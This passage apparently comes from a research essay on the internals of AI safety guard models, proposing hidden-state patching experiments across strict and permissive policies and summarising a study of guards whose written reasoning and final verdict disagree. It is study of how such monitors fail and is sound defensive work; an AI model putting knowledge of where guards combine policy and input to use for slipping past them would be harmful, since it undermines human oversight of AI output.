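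Another test would copy hidden states from the run with the permissive policy into the run with the strict one, a few tokens at a time, and record when the verdict changed. This could show where the guard combines the policy with the item. The order of the prompt matters because a token's hidden state in these models depends only on the text up to that token. If the policy comes first, the item's hidden states can already depend on the rules. If it comes last, the item's hidden states are the same under every policy, so the guard must combine the item with the rules at later tokens.

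Hidden states would be less useful for identifying an ambiguous policy. The direct test is to have several people apply the same text and then rewrite the clauses they disagree on. If the rewrite removes both the human disagreement and the guard's errors, the original wording probably caused the errors.

The closest existing evidence concerns guards that reach one conclusion in their reasoning and give a different verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) that contributed to the written reasoning and heads that contributed to the verdict, then summarised each set as a vector. When the reasoning and verdict were less consistent with the policy and with each other, the relationship between the two vectors was further from the one typical of consistent items.

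Harder items could cause both the inconsistency and the unusual vectors, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Wang and colleagues also trained guards to preserve the usual relationship. For their larger guard, this raised average F1 from 81.1% to 81.6% on prompts and from 80.8% to 81.7% on responses. Training on random heads helped less, which suggests that the choice of heads matters. But the guards worked under a single policy, so the experiment doesn't show what changes inside a guard when the same item is judged under a different policy.
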